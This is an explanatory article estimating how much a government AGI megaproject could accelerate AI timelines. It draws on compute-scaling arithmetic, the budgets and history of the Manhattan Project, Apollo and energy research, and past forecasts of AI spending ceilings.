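# How much a state-funded AGI project could shorten AI timelines

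## Training compute, spending and timelines

A state-funded AGI project is a proposed government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Proposals usually involve the United States and take the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as models. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation.

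*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, defines such a project as one that the US government starts and that brings the private sector's AI resources, above all computing hardware, together in one place. The project must also spend a share of gross domestic product (GDP) on computing similar to what the Manhattan Project or Apollo spent at their peaks, which was about 0.4% and 0.8%. In the 2025 economy, those shares came to roughly $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Existing government AI programmes are far smaller and have other aims. For example, the Genesis Mission, led by the US Energy Department, uses AI to speed up scientific research. Federal agencies have committed a little over $5 billion to its 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

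Private companies are already spending their own money trying to build AGI, so a state project would largely affect when it arrives. The acceleration from a state project is the difference between the expected arrival date with the project and the expected date without it. More money could bring that date forward because AI systems have improved as companies have used more computation to train them, and computation is expensive.

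### From money to capability

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on a large body of text and other data. Each addition or multiplication during training is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in the whole run. Engineers measure chip speed in FLOP per second.

According to Epoch AI's figures, Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, using about 4×10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 16,000 of them running at full speed for 72 days would have performed about 10²⁶. The actual run reached about 40% of that, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

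Berg and Ho estimate that a dollar spent on H100 hardware buys 2.2×10¹⁰ FLOP per second, and that about a fifth of the budget goes on things other than hardware. At those rates, a $1 billion budget would buy the equivalent of nearly 18,000 H100s. Running for 100 days at 40% of full speed, these would perform about 6×10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times the training compute of GPT-4. A $10 billion budget would buy ten times as much compute, provided the chips are for sale and somebody can house and power them.

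Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Over the same period, the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, while chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, close to the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth has come from companies' bigger budgets and a quarter from better chips, which is why a government with a very large budget looks like it could make a difference.

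The link from compute to capability is looser. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an older analysis, credited about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. Much of the remainder came from algorithmic progress: better methods that give the same capability for less compute. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), combines the two by multiplying them:

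effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A new method that halves the compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability helps a laboratory as much as doubling its chips. Ho's best guess is that such gains amount to about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The range is wide because laboratories publish little about their training runs. The estimate also includes improvements in training data, which Ho suspects account for much of the total. Spending also produces algorithmic progress, by paying for researchers and for chips to run their experiments, but nobody knows in advance how much progress a given sum will produce.

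### Converting a compute multiplier into years

Suppose that without a state project the largest training run grows by a factor of *g* each year. Starting from size *C*, it reaches *C* × *g*ᵗ after *t* years. Now suppose that a project makes a run *m* times larger possible straight away. Companies would have reached that size by themselves once *g*ᵗ equalled *m*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the length of the wait that the project skips:

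years gained = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

At *g* = 4, the growth rate in Epoch AI's older reports, a fourfold jump in compute gains exactly one year, because companies would have made the same step by the following year. A sixteenfold jump gains two years, and a tenfold jump gains 2.30 / 1.39 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months. Berg and Ho's headline estimate of a gain of about two years corresponds to a jump of about sixteenfold at this rate. Because the gain grows with the logarithm of compute, each extra year costs more than the one before. At fixed chip prices, the second year costs three times as much as the first, and a third would cost four times as much as the second.

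The answer depends just as heavily on *g*. The table shows the years gained for the same three jumps at four growth rates.

| Yearly growth without the project (*g*) | *m* = 4 | *m* = 10 | *m* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4× | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.4× | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.2 |

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year on average since 2020, but there are several reasons to expect slower growth in future. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, whose length Epoch AI found has increased about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects run length to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027, and without that contribution, fivefold growth would drop to about 3.6-fold. Lead times, the delays between deciding to build something and being able to use it, also grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute, according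 to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

The 2.5-fold row shows how fast the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown since 2024. The top laboratories have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) points out that they can't keep outpacing total production this way, because their growth will follow it more closely once their share is large. The bottom row shows the most pessimistic case for private scaling, in which funding stops rising. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that growth would then fall from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold, the rate at which chip performance per dollar improves.

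The same jump saves more time when growth is slower, because the project skips a longer wait. At 1.4-fold growth a year, companies need almost seven years to scale up tenfold, and a government willing to pay could save most of that time. At fivefold a year they need 17 months, and building the data centres could take up much of that. A state project would therefore save the most time if private investment had stalled, and the least during an investment boom.

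If private growth changes during the wait, the time at each growth rate has to be calculated separately and added up. Suppose a project makes a tenfold jump when private growth will continue at fourfold a year for one more year, then fall to 1.4-fold. Companies grow fourfold in the first year and need another 2.7 years to cover the remaining factor of 2.5. They take 3.7 years in total to match the jump, more than twice as long as the formula gives for constant fourfold growth.

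### One jump or faster growth

The formula applies to a single jump, after which the project's compute keeps growing at the old rate. Such a jump shortens timelines by the same number of months whether AGI needs slightly more compute than the new maximum or a thousand times more.

A lasting rise in the growth rate works differently, because the lead grows over time. A project might lift yearly growth in compute from fourfold to tenfold and keep it there. If AGI takes 100 times the compute of today's largest run, companies would get there in 3.3 years and the project in two, a gain of 1.3 years. If it takes 10,000 times the compute, companies would need 6.6 years and the project four, a gain of 2.6 years. Sustaining this growth is much harder than making one large purchase. Tenfold growth for four years multiplies compute by 10,000, and even with chips improving at their recent pace, the bill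 would be about 2,000 times larger at the end than at the start.

A state project would shorten timelines less if the government bought many chips once and then stopped. If the purchase raises compute tenfold and private compute grows fourfold a year, companies catch up after 20 months. If AGI needs 100 times the starting compute, companies would overtake the project before anyone reached AGI, and the purchase would not bring AGI any closer. A spending peak like that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo therefore shortens timelines by the full number of years only if it is high enough to reach AGI outright, or if somebody then expands the project's compute as fast as companies expand theirs.

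### New money or existing chips

A government could get its larger training run by paying for chips that nobody would otherwise have bought, or by consolidating chips that several companies already own into one project. Consolidation depends more on legal authority or persuasion than on funding.

Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four to five, moving scaling forward by about a year. The formula gives a similar figure of 12 to 14 months at *g* = 4. The older Epoch AI report that analysed Llama allows a rough check. Its guess is that by 2030 the best-equipped company would hold about a third of US power capacity for AI data centres. Pooling everything would then triple what the leader has, for a gain of nine to ten months.

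A state-funded project could pool more than the laboratories' own chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Adding all the rest would give the three laboratories 3.3 to 5 times as much compute as they had, but no single government could reach this upper limit, because many of the chips are in other countries and most are already in use.

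Consolidating existing chips can increase the size of the largest training run once, but it doesn't add to the world's supply of chips or raise the growth rate. New spending could in principle raise the growth rate by financing chip factories, power plants and data centres, though these take years to build. Until they are ready, a government that spends more on chips is competing with private buyers for the same output. At the extreme, this crowding out has the same effect as consolidation at a higher price, because chips move from private buyers to the government and the total doesn't change. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they leave out the "substantial price effects" of so much extra demand.

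### What the conversion takes for granted

Counting years in this way assumes that compute is the limiting input, so that a laboratory with *m* times the compute would be further along. It also assumes that methods, data and engineering will be ready for the larger run when the chips arrive.

Recent evidence weakens the idea that training compute is what limits laboratories. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, citing a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. xAI's Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists, took about 5×10²⁶. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. In 100 days at 40% of full speed, it could perform about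 5×10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Grok 4's total. Companies evidently see better uses for many of their chips than a single very large training run.

Kaplan's figures also show capability rising after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) measures progress at that stage by pretraining loss, which does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. This is only weak evidence against the importance of compute, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, as do the experiments researchers run to find better methods. Ho cites a member of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team who said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, and testing them at large scale takes a lot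 of chips. A state project with *m* times the compute might therefore gain more from running more experiments than from one giant training run. The formula does not include that gain, and extra experiments probably bring diminishing returns.

If AGI requires a certain level of effective compute, companies approach it by increasing training compute by a factor of *g* and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of *a* each year. A state project that multiplies compute by *m* but doesn't speed up algorithmic progress gains only ln(*m*) / ln(*g* × *a*) years. With *g* = 4 and Ho's guess of *a* = 10, the sixteenfold jump that looked like two years saves nine months. At the ends of Ho's range, it saves 16 months if *a* = 2 and six months if *a* = 50. The two-year estimate holds only if the project also has, when the chips are ready, the methods that researchers would otherwise have found two years later.

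Having more chips might itself lead to some of those methods, because certain algorithms give larger gains at larger scale. Ho describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. If algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way, a jump in compute brings part of it forward, and the time gained rises from nine months back towards two years. How far it rises is uncertain, because the experiment stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a hundred million times below today's large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suspects that the effect is small in companies' own figures, because they probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes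 little in that time.

Other parts of the work take time whatever the budget. Before a very large run, engineers do smaller trial runs to find out what breaks, and each has to finish before the next can use its results. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5 took more time and far more human effort to train than its developers expected.

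## 1942 to 1969: what money bought in the Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb three and a half years after President Roosevelt first approved the work, and Apollo landed people on the Moon eight years after Congress funded it. Stine (2009) compared the two projects' budgets in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report. She also included the federal energy research that followed the 1973 oil embargo, though most observers consider that research less successful.

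| Programme | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Fiscal years | Average per year | Peak share of federal outlays | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research at its height, 1975–1980 | $40 billion | 6 | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

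The GDP shares cover only each program's peak year. Apollo's spending peaked in fiscal 1966, three years before the landing, and then fell quickly. The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, which would put most of the peak after Japan's surrender. Its percentages fit 1945 better, because 1% of outlays and 0.4% of GDP imply total government spending of about 40% of GDP, a wartime level.

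Apollo's share is 0.4% here but 0.8% in Epoch AI's estimate, partly because Berg and Ho count everything NASA spent and Stine counts Apollo alone. According to Stine, NASA received $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo, so adding the rest of NASA raises the share only to about 0.6%. A share of 0.8% would need about $6 billion, so Berg and Ho probably also used a broader measure of NASA's spending. An Apollo-sized AI project would cost twice as much at the higher share as at the lower one. If private compute grows fourfold a year, that factor of two is worth six months of acceleration.

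### How the Manhattan Project turned money into speed

By 1940, physicists knew roughly what a bomb would need. In March, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee scientists in Britain, estimated the amount of uranium-235 required, and their figure was within about a factor of ten of 10 kilograms. Obtaining uranium-235 was the hard part, because it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and behaves almost identically to the rest in chemical reactions. The Manhattan Project spent more than 90% of its money on building factories and producing bomb material, and less than 10% on developing and making the weapons.

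Nobody knew which production method would work, so the government paid for several at once. In May 1942 it was backing five, each expected to cost about $100 million, according to Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). Together they would cost more than three times the original estimate of $148 million for the whole project from 1942 to 1944. Four of them reached production. The fifth, which used centrifuges, had looked like one of the two best options in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and officials cancelled its plant in November 1942. The rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so a project that had picked a single favourite early could easily have picked the wrong one. The government also paid for two bomb designs, one using uranium and the other plutonium, and both worked.

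The Manhattan Project adopted another method of enriching uranium, thermal diffusion, late in its work. The physicist Philip Abelson had developed it for the US Navy. Each column had a steam-heated nickel pipe inside a cooled copper pipe, with a uranium compound in the narrow gap between them. The lighter uranium drifted towards the hot wall and rose, so slightly enriched material collected at the top. Scientists advising the government had turned the method down in early 1943. They calculated that a plant able to make weapons-grade uranium by this method alone would cost about $75 million and produce nothing before 1946.

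In spring 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, saw that the columns could supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants instead. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, approved a plant called S-50 on 24 June 1944. It began enriching uranium on 16 September, 69 days after construction started, according to the National Park Service. About a third of the plant was complete by then. Leaks held October's output to about 10 pounds, but by June 1945 the plant was producing more than 12,000 pounds a month. From March that year the three enrichment plants worked in sequence. S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.71% to 0.89%, a second plant raised it to about 23%, and a third to about 89%.

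Abelson recalled, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The S-50 Plant*, that the plant cost $25 million and that congressional testimony credited it with shortening the war by seven days. Another estimate is that it made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb available a week earlier. S-50 therefore added about 1% to the project's total cost and took about two-thirds of 1% off the three years that Groves's team needed. These are rough figures for one plant, but they are the closest thing to a measured price of speed in the programme's history. Abelson thought the plant a bargain because he reckoned the war cost about a billion dollars a day. Even at a tenth of that, ending the war seven days sooner would have saved 28 times what the plant cost.

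Groves later wrote that he would have built S-50 sooner, larger and with more time for design if he had understood its possibilities. The rush also harmed workers. The National Park Service says S-50 had a higher accident rate than the other plants, possibly because construction and operating crews often worked in the same areas. No one died in accidents there, but two men died in September 1944 when a cylinder exploded at the Navy's pilot plant in Philadelphia, where crews were training for S-50. Investigators blamed the use of steel cylinders with nickel linings, which the Navy had instead of solid nickel ones because the Army had taken over nickel production.

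The Army could do this because the project had priority access to scarce goods. The Manhattan District's history, *General Priorities Program*, lists a special AAA priority rating and measures such as substituting silver for copper. Berg and Ho compare the rating to the Defense Production Act, which the US government could use today to put an AI project's orders first. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and drew leading physicists to Los Alamos, much as a merged AI project would draw researchers from other laboratories. It also faced little political delay. Stine writes that in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check", though they knew almost nothing about the project.

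The Manhattan Project's planners expected to finish in 1944 for $148 million, but the project finished in 1945 for about $2.2 billion, or 15 times as much. Some of the money bought speed, and some paid for work the planners had not foreseen.

### What economists have found about cost and duration

In 1962 the economists Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer proposed that a development project can finish sooner only at a higher cost, and that each further month saved costs more than the one before. Managers can save time by assigning more people, though each extra person helps less. They can also start one step before they have learned everything from the previous one, or pursue several approaches at once.

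Richard Nelson worked through an example of the last method in 1961, which Scherer retells. An air force wants a new fighter, and building and testing a prototype takes 20 months and $10 million. With a probability of 40%, the design turns out to be good, and finishing it takes another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise, finishing takes another 50 months and $100 million. If the air force builds several prototypes at once, it can finish a good one if there is one. Nelson's assumptions give these results:

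| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost of each extra month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | – |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | none (cost falls) |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $0.6 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $2.2 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $4.8 million |

The second prototype saves both time and money, because it makes the air force less likely to be stuck with a bad design. After that, each month saved quickly gets more expensive. If a month is worth $1 million to the air force, it should build three prototypes. Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building one prototype, testing it, and starting another only if the first is bad. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million and takes 65.7 months, which is cheaper and slower than anything in the table.

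*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) showed that the pattern holds generally when researchers have many possible approaches and each is unlikely to work. Suppose there are ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 89%, whether researchers try them together or one at a time. Trying all ten together takes one period and costs ten units. Trying them in turn and stopping at the first success takes about 4.5 periods and costs about 4.5 units on average. Shortening a programme raises its cost by more when the sponsor wants to be more certain of success. In Scherer's calculations, compressing a programme from 25 periods into one multiplied its expected cost by 2 for an 80% chance and by 4.3 for a 99% chance.

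The larger the benefits that begin when a project succeeds, the more approaches a sponsor should fund at once to finish sooner. This is why spending that would be wasteful in a university laboratory made sense during a world war.

General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that there was no trade-off between speed and cost, because the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer replied that Schriever was thinking of the overheads that accumulate when a project drags on. *Large Nondefense R&D Projects in the Budget*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office by Moore and Webre (1991), partly supports Schriever, because it found that annual spending caps would raise the total cost of big projects. Both views can be right, since speeding up a slow project may save money, while speeding up a fast one costs more and more. AI companies are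 already racing each other, so a crash programme would probably start at a point where going faster is expensive.

All of this is theory with illustrative numbers. Scherer acknowledged in 1966 that the trade-off is exceptionally difficult to measure, because nobody can run the same research project twice under controlled conditions. He also suggested that one organisation may not get the full benefit of parallel work, because its teams tend to follow the approach its professional leaders favour. If so, several AI laboratories under one management might explore fewer ideas than they did as rivals.

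### How many years the programmes saved

No one can say with much confidence how much earlier the atomic bomb or the Moon landing came because of the money. An estimate requires a comparison with what would have happened without that money, and the available comparisons are poor.

The natural comparison for the Manhattan Project is with other countries' bomb programs. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010), Germany was little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, and Japan could not keep its research a high priority as shortages grew. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, but its program benefited from the American one. Soviet scientists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, and spies had passed them details of the American design. Without the Manhattan Project, they would probably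 have taken longer, so the four-year gap is not a reliable estimate of the time the project saved.

On the other hand, a smaller American programme might have produced a bomb not long after 1945. Germany's failure shows the result of a weak and disorganised effort, but not how much the last billion dollars bought in the United States. The S-50 estimate addresses that kind of question, but only for one plant and one week.

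Congress funded Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human in space. The first landing followed in July 1969, and the United States stopped landing people in December 1972. No other country has landed people on the Moon, so there is no other landing date to compare with Apollo's. Apollo may have brought the landing forward by several decades, or the acceleration may be impossible to define, since it is unclear who else would have paid. Its budget decided whether the landing happened at all. Private companies are already paying to build AGI, so a state project has much less time to save, and we can't estimate how much from Apollo's timetable.

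### Energy research, where money did not bring speed

Between 1975 and 1980, federal energy research cost about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same annual average as Apollo. Over 35 years it cost more than either Apollo or the Manhattan Project, but it produced no equivalent of the bomb or the Moon landing. The best-known failure was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress set up in 1980 to support large fuel projects too risky for industry. It closed in 1986 after energy prices fell, the Reagan administration withheld its support, and environmental and administrative problems mounted.

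Stine explains the difference mainly through goals and customers. The Manhattan Project had to build a bomb, and Apollo had to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home, so everyone could tell whether they had succeeded. Energy research had to make energy supplies more diverse, commercially viable and cleaner all at once, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, but new energy technology had to compete in a market where cheap oil could make it worthless. The Manhattan Project and Apollo also responded to a military or Cold War threat that kept politicians committed, whereas the energy threat was largely economic.

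The state of the science probably mattered too, though Stine doesn't list it among her criteria. Groves's scientists had an estimate of how much material they needed, and Apollo's engineers knew that rockets could put a person into space. The remaining problems were very hard, but mostly ones of engineering and production.

This comparison can't separate the effect of these conditions from the effect of money. Energy research peaked at only 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the share the other two programs reached, and its funding fell steadily during the 1980s. Larger and longer-lasting funding might have produced better results. Still, its annual funding was similar to Apollo's, so the budget alone seems unlikely to explain the results.

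### Whether AI meets the conditions

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), a critique of nuclear analogies in AI policy. The comparison is more useful for estimating timelines if an AGI project would have a clear target, settled science and one customer.

AGI is a much vaguer target than a Moon landing, because researchers disagree about which tests would show that a system has reached it. A government could set a more concrete goal, such as a training run of a certain size, but completing it might not produce AGI. The science is also less settled. Companies can predict fairly well how much a larger run will improve a model's ability to predict text, but they have no counterpart to Frisch and Peierls's estimate, because nobody knows how much compute AGI requires. This uncertainty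 makes it hard to choose a large enough budget. It also strengthens the case for funding several approaches, the part of the Manhattan Project that best suits uncertain science.

AGI would also have different customers from the bomb. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that AGI will be a general-purpose technology, useful in many fields, whereas the bomb had a single use. They add that a secret military project would damage public trust and could provoke a race with China that the United States might lose. They prefer Apollo as a model because it was civilian and open and involved much of society.

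Apollo's goal was as narrow as the Manhattan Project's, and the government was the only customer for both. Chessen and Martell want their AGI programme to spread AI through the economy, improve education and health care, fund safety research, collect national data, expand energy production and conduct diplomacy with China. Those goals make it more like the energy programmes than Apollo. Their proposal is a reasonable answer to who should benefit from AGI, but a weak plan for reaching it sooner. The main exception is their call to fund technical approaches that companies neglect, which could speed up progress if today's methods stall.

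Gibbons and the historian Adam Tooze make a different complaint, that the analogy hides how much of AI is in private hands. Gibbons quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful system that anyone can use and improve. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers, so she would consider a faster programme a mistake even if it worked. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, traces today's race to private greed and risky finance, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

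Tooze's most relevant point for timelines is that AI is already well funded. Groves had no commercial rivals building bombs, so nearly everything his budget bought was new. Rival AI companies already try different methods in parallel, order chips years ahead and start building data centres before they know exactly how they will use them. A government that paid for more of the same would gain less speed per dollar than Groves did. Its main advantage would be powers that companies lack, such as priority over other buyers and the authority to merge companies' resources.

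## 2018 to 2024: from a ceiling on AI spending to a proposal for a government project

Years before the US-China Commission proposed a state AGI project, forecasters used the Manhattan Project and Apollo to estimate when AI spending would have to stop growing so quickly. The cost of the largest training runs was rising far faster than the economy, so eventually nobody would be able to pay for the next one. Forecasters used the two programmes to judge how much a rich country might spend on a single technical goal, and treated that amount as a ceiling on AI spending.

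### Three ceilings

In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, an almost elevenfold increase each year. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, had used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that made neural networks popular. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford this growth.

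Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. Although computation was getting ten times cheaper every four to twelve years, the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that the US government, probably the richest possible buyer, would spend at most 1% of GDP on one run, which was then $200 billion, or 20,000 times AlphaGo Zero's cost. The trend would reach that limit in five to six years, so growth would have to stall in 2023 or 2024. Companies would reach their limit of about $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent each year on research and development, in 2022 or early 2023.

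The 1% figure was too high because it came from dividing the Manhattan Project's whole three-year cost by GDP in 1945 alone. The project's share of GDP in its peak year was about 0.4%. Using that figure would have cut Carey's ceiling to about $80 billion, but costs were rising so quickly that spending would have reached it only five to seven months earlier.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a spending limit as one input to a forecast of when somebody could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, rather than by human-level performance. She based the compute requirement on comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation in a human brain.

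Cotra based her spending limit on the megaprojects, which suggested that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP for four years. She raised this to 1% for five years because transformative AI would probably be worth more than a bomb or a Moon landing. She assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run, so that run could cost 1% of one year's GDP. Cotra expected the largest run to cost about $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double about every two years, so it would reach the ceiling of around $400 billion in the early 2040s.

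In *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated the cost of continuing OpenAI's trend. They put the price of a petaFLOPS-day, the work that a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations a second completes in a day, at about $450 on Google's chips. If the trend continued, a single training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, by May 2023. The cost would pass Apollo's annual cost in October 2024 and US GDP in June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027.

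Lohn and Musser put Apollo's annual cost at 2.2% of GDP, or $450 billion in today's economy. The Congressional Research Service gives 2.2% as Apollo's peak share of federal spending and 0.4% as its share of GDP, so Lohn and Musser probably confused the two. At 0.4%, Apollo's equivalent would be about $80 billion, and the trend would have passed it eight months earlier.

| Forecast | Ceiling on spending | Largest run at the ceiling | When growth would stall |
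|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, companies | $20 billion | 10²⁷ to 9×10²⁷ FLOP | 2022 to early 2023 |
| Carey, government | $200 billion (1% of GDP) | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10²⁹ FLOP | 2023 to 2024 |
| Cotra | About $400 billion (1% of GDP) | About 10³¹ FLOP | Early 2040s |
| Lohn and Musser, at Apollo's cost | $450 billion (2.2% of GDP) | 9×10²⁸ FLOP | October 2024 |

Each forecast's compute figures follow from its own growth rates and prices. Cotra's date is much later because she started from actual spending, which was well below OpenAI's trend by 2020.

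Lohn and Musser thought chips might run out even before money did. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and that by the end of 2025 a single training run on the trend would need every chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not done so already. They advised the US government to train and attract researchers instead of simply trying to outspend its rivals on computing.

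### What happened instead

The trend in compute ended long before anyone reached a spending ceiling. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days to train, not quite double AlphaGo Zero's 1,860. The online essay *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* calculates that compute for the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have taken a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million, less than a four-thousandth of Carey's limit for companies.

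Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the trend could not last. They also expected progress to depend less on scale, but companies kept scaling, at a slower rate that they could afford for much longer. Carey had calculated that a training run using as much computation as a human brain does in eighteen years, about 6×10²⁶ FLOP by a middle estimate, would be possible by early 2022. Companies came close in 2025, when xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

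Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) repeated Carey's calculation with newer data, in which compute doubled every six months. Growth at that rate could continue for about 8 more years if chips improved slowly, 12 if moderately and 18 if fast. Epoch AI gave the 8-year case a weight of 75%. Its median projection for the largest training run of 2025 was about 8×10²⁵ FLOP, and its range went up to 1.4×10²⁶. Grok 4's training used more than three times the top of that range.

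Cotra's forecast is a more useful test, because she did not rely on OpenAI's trend. According to Astral Codex Ten's review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), she got the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices about right but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She based her estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She slowed that to a halving every two to three years, or about 30% a year, because researchers could not optimise directly for a transformative system that did not yet exist. The actual rate between 2020 and 2025 was about threefold a year, according to the Epoch AI data that the review uses, and Anson Ho's more recent guess is tenfold.

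Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, and her median date of about 2050 now looks too late. The analyst John Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of her model and got 2030. At the faster rate, a tenfold jump in compute would save a state project less than 12 months instead of 22.

Whether private spending has a ceiling matters even more. In Carey's scenario, companies stop at $20 billion and a government can spend $200 billion. Companies would then need four to twelve years to match the government's training run, because they would have to wait for chips to become ten times cheaper. With fourfold yearly growth instead of a ceiling, the same lead would last only 20 months. Private spending has kept growing so far. In 2026, companies' combined spending passed the shares of GDP reached by the Manhattan Project and Apollo,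 though no known single run has cost close to $200 billion.

### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

By 2024 some forecasters expected private companies to spend far more than the old megaprojects had. In June of that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted both a trillion-dollar computing cluster and a government takeover of AGI development. He extended the growth of the largest training clusters as follows:

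| Year | Size in H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

These figures are rough. Each cluster is ten times the size of the one two years before, which is growth of 3.2-fold a year, a little slower than Epoch AI's fourfold. The forecast has held up for 2026, since the Colossus 2 data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The 2030 cluster is less plausible because it would use more than a fifth of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner thought American natural gas could power it if governments relaxed permitting rules and companies dropped some of their climate commitments.

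He also expected total AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by about 2027, or roughly 3% of US GDP. He put the peak of the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4% of GDP, about $100 billion a year in today's economy, and remarked on how small that was. On his figures, a government spending at that rate would add only a tenth to what companies were already spending.

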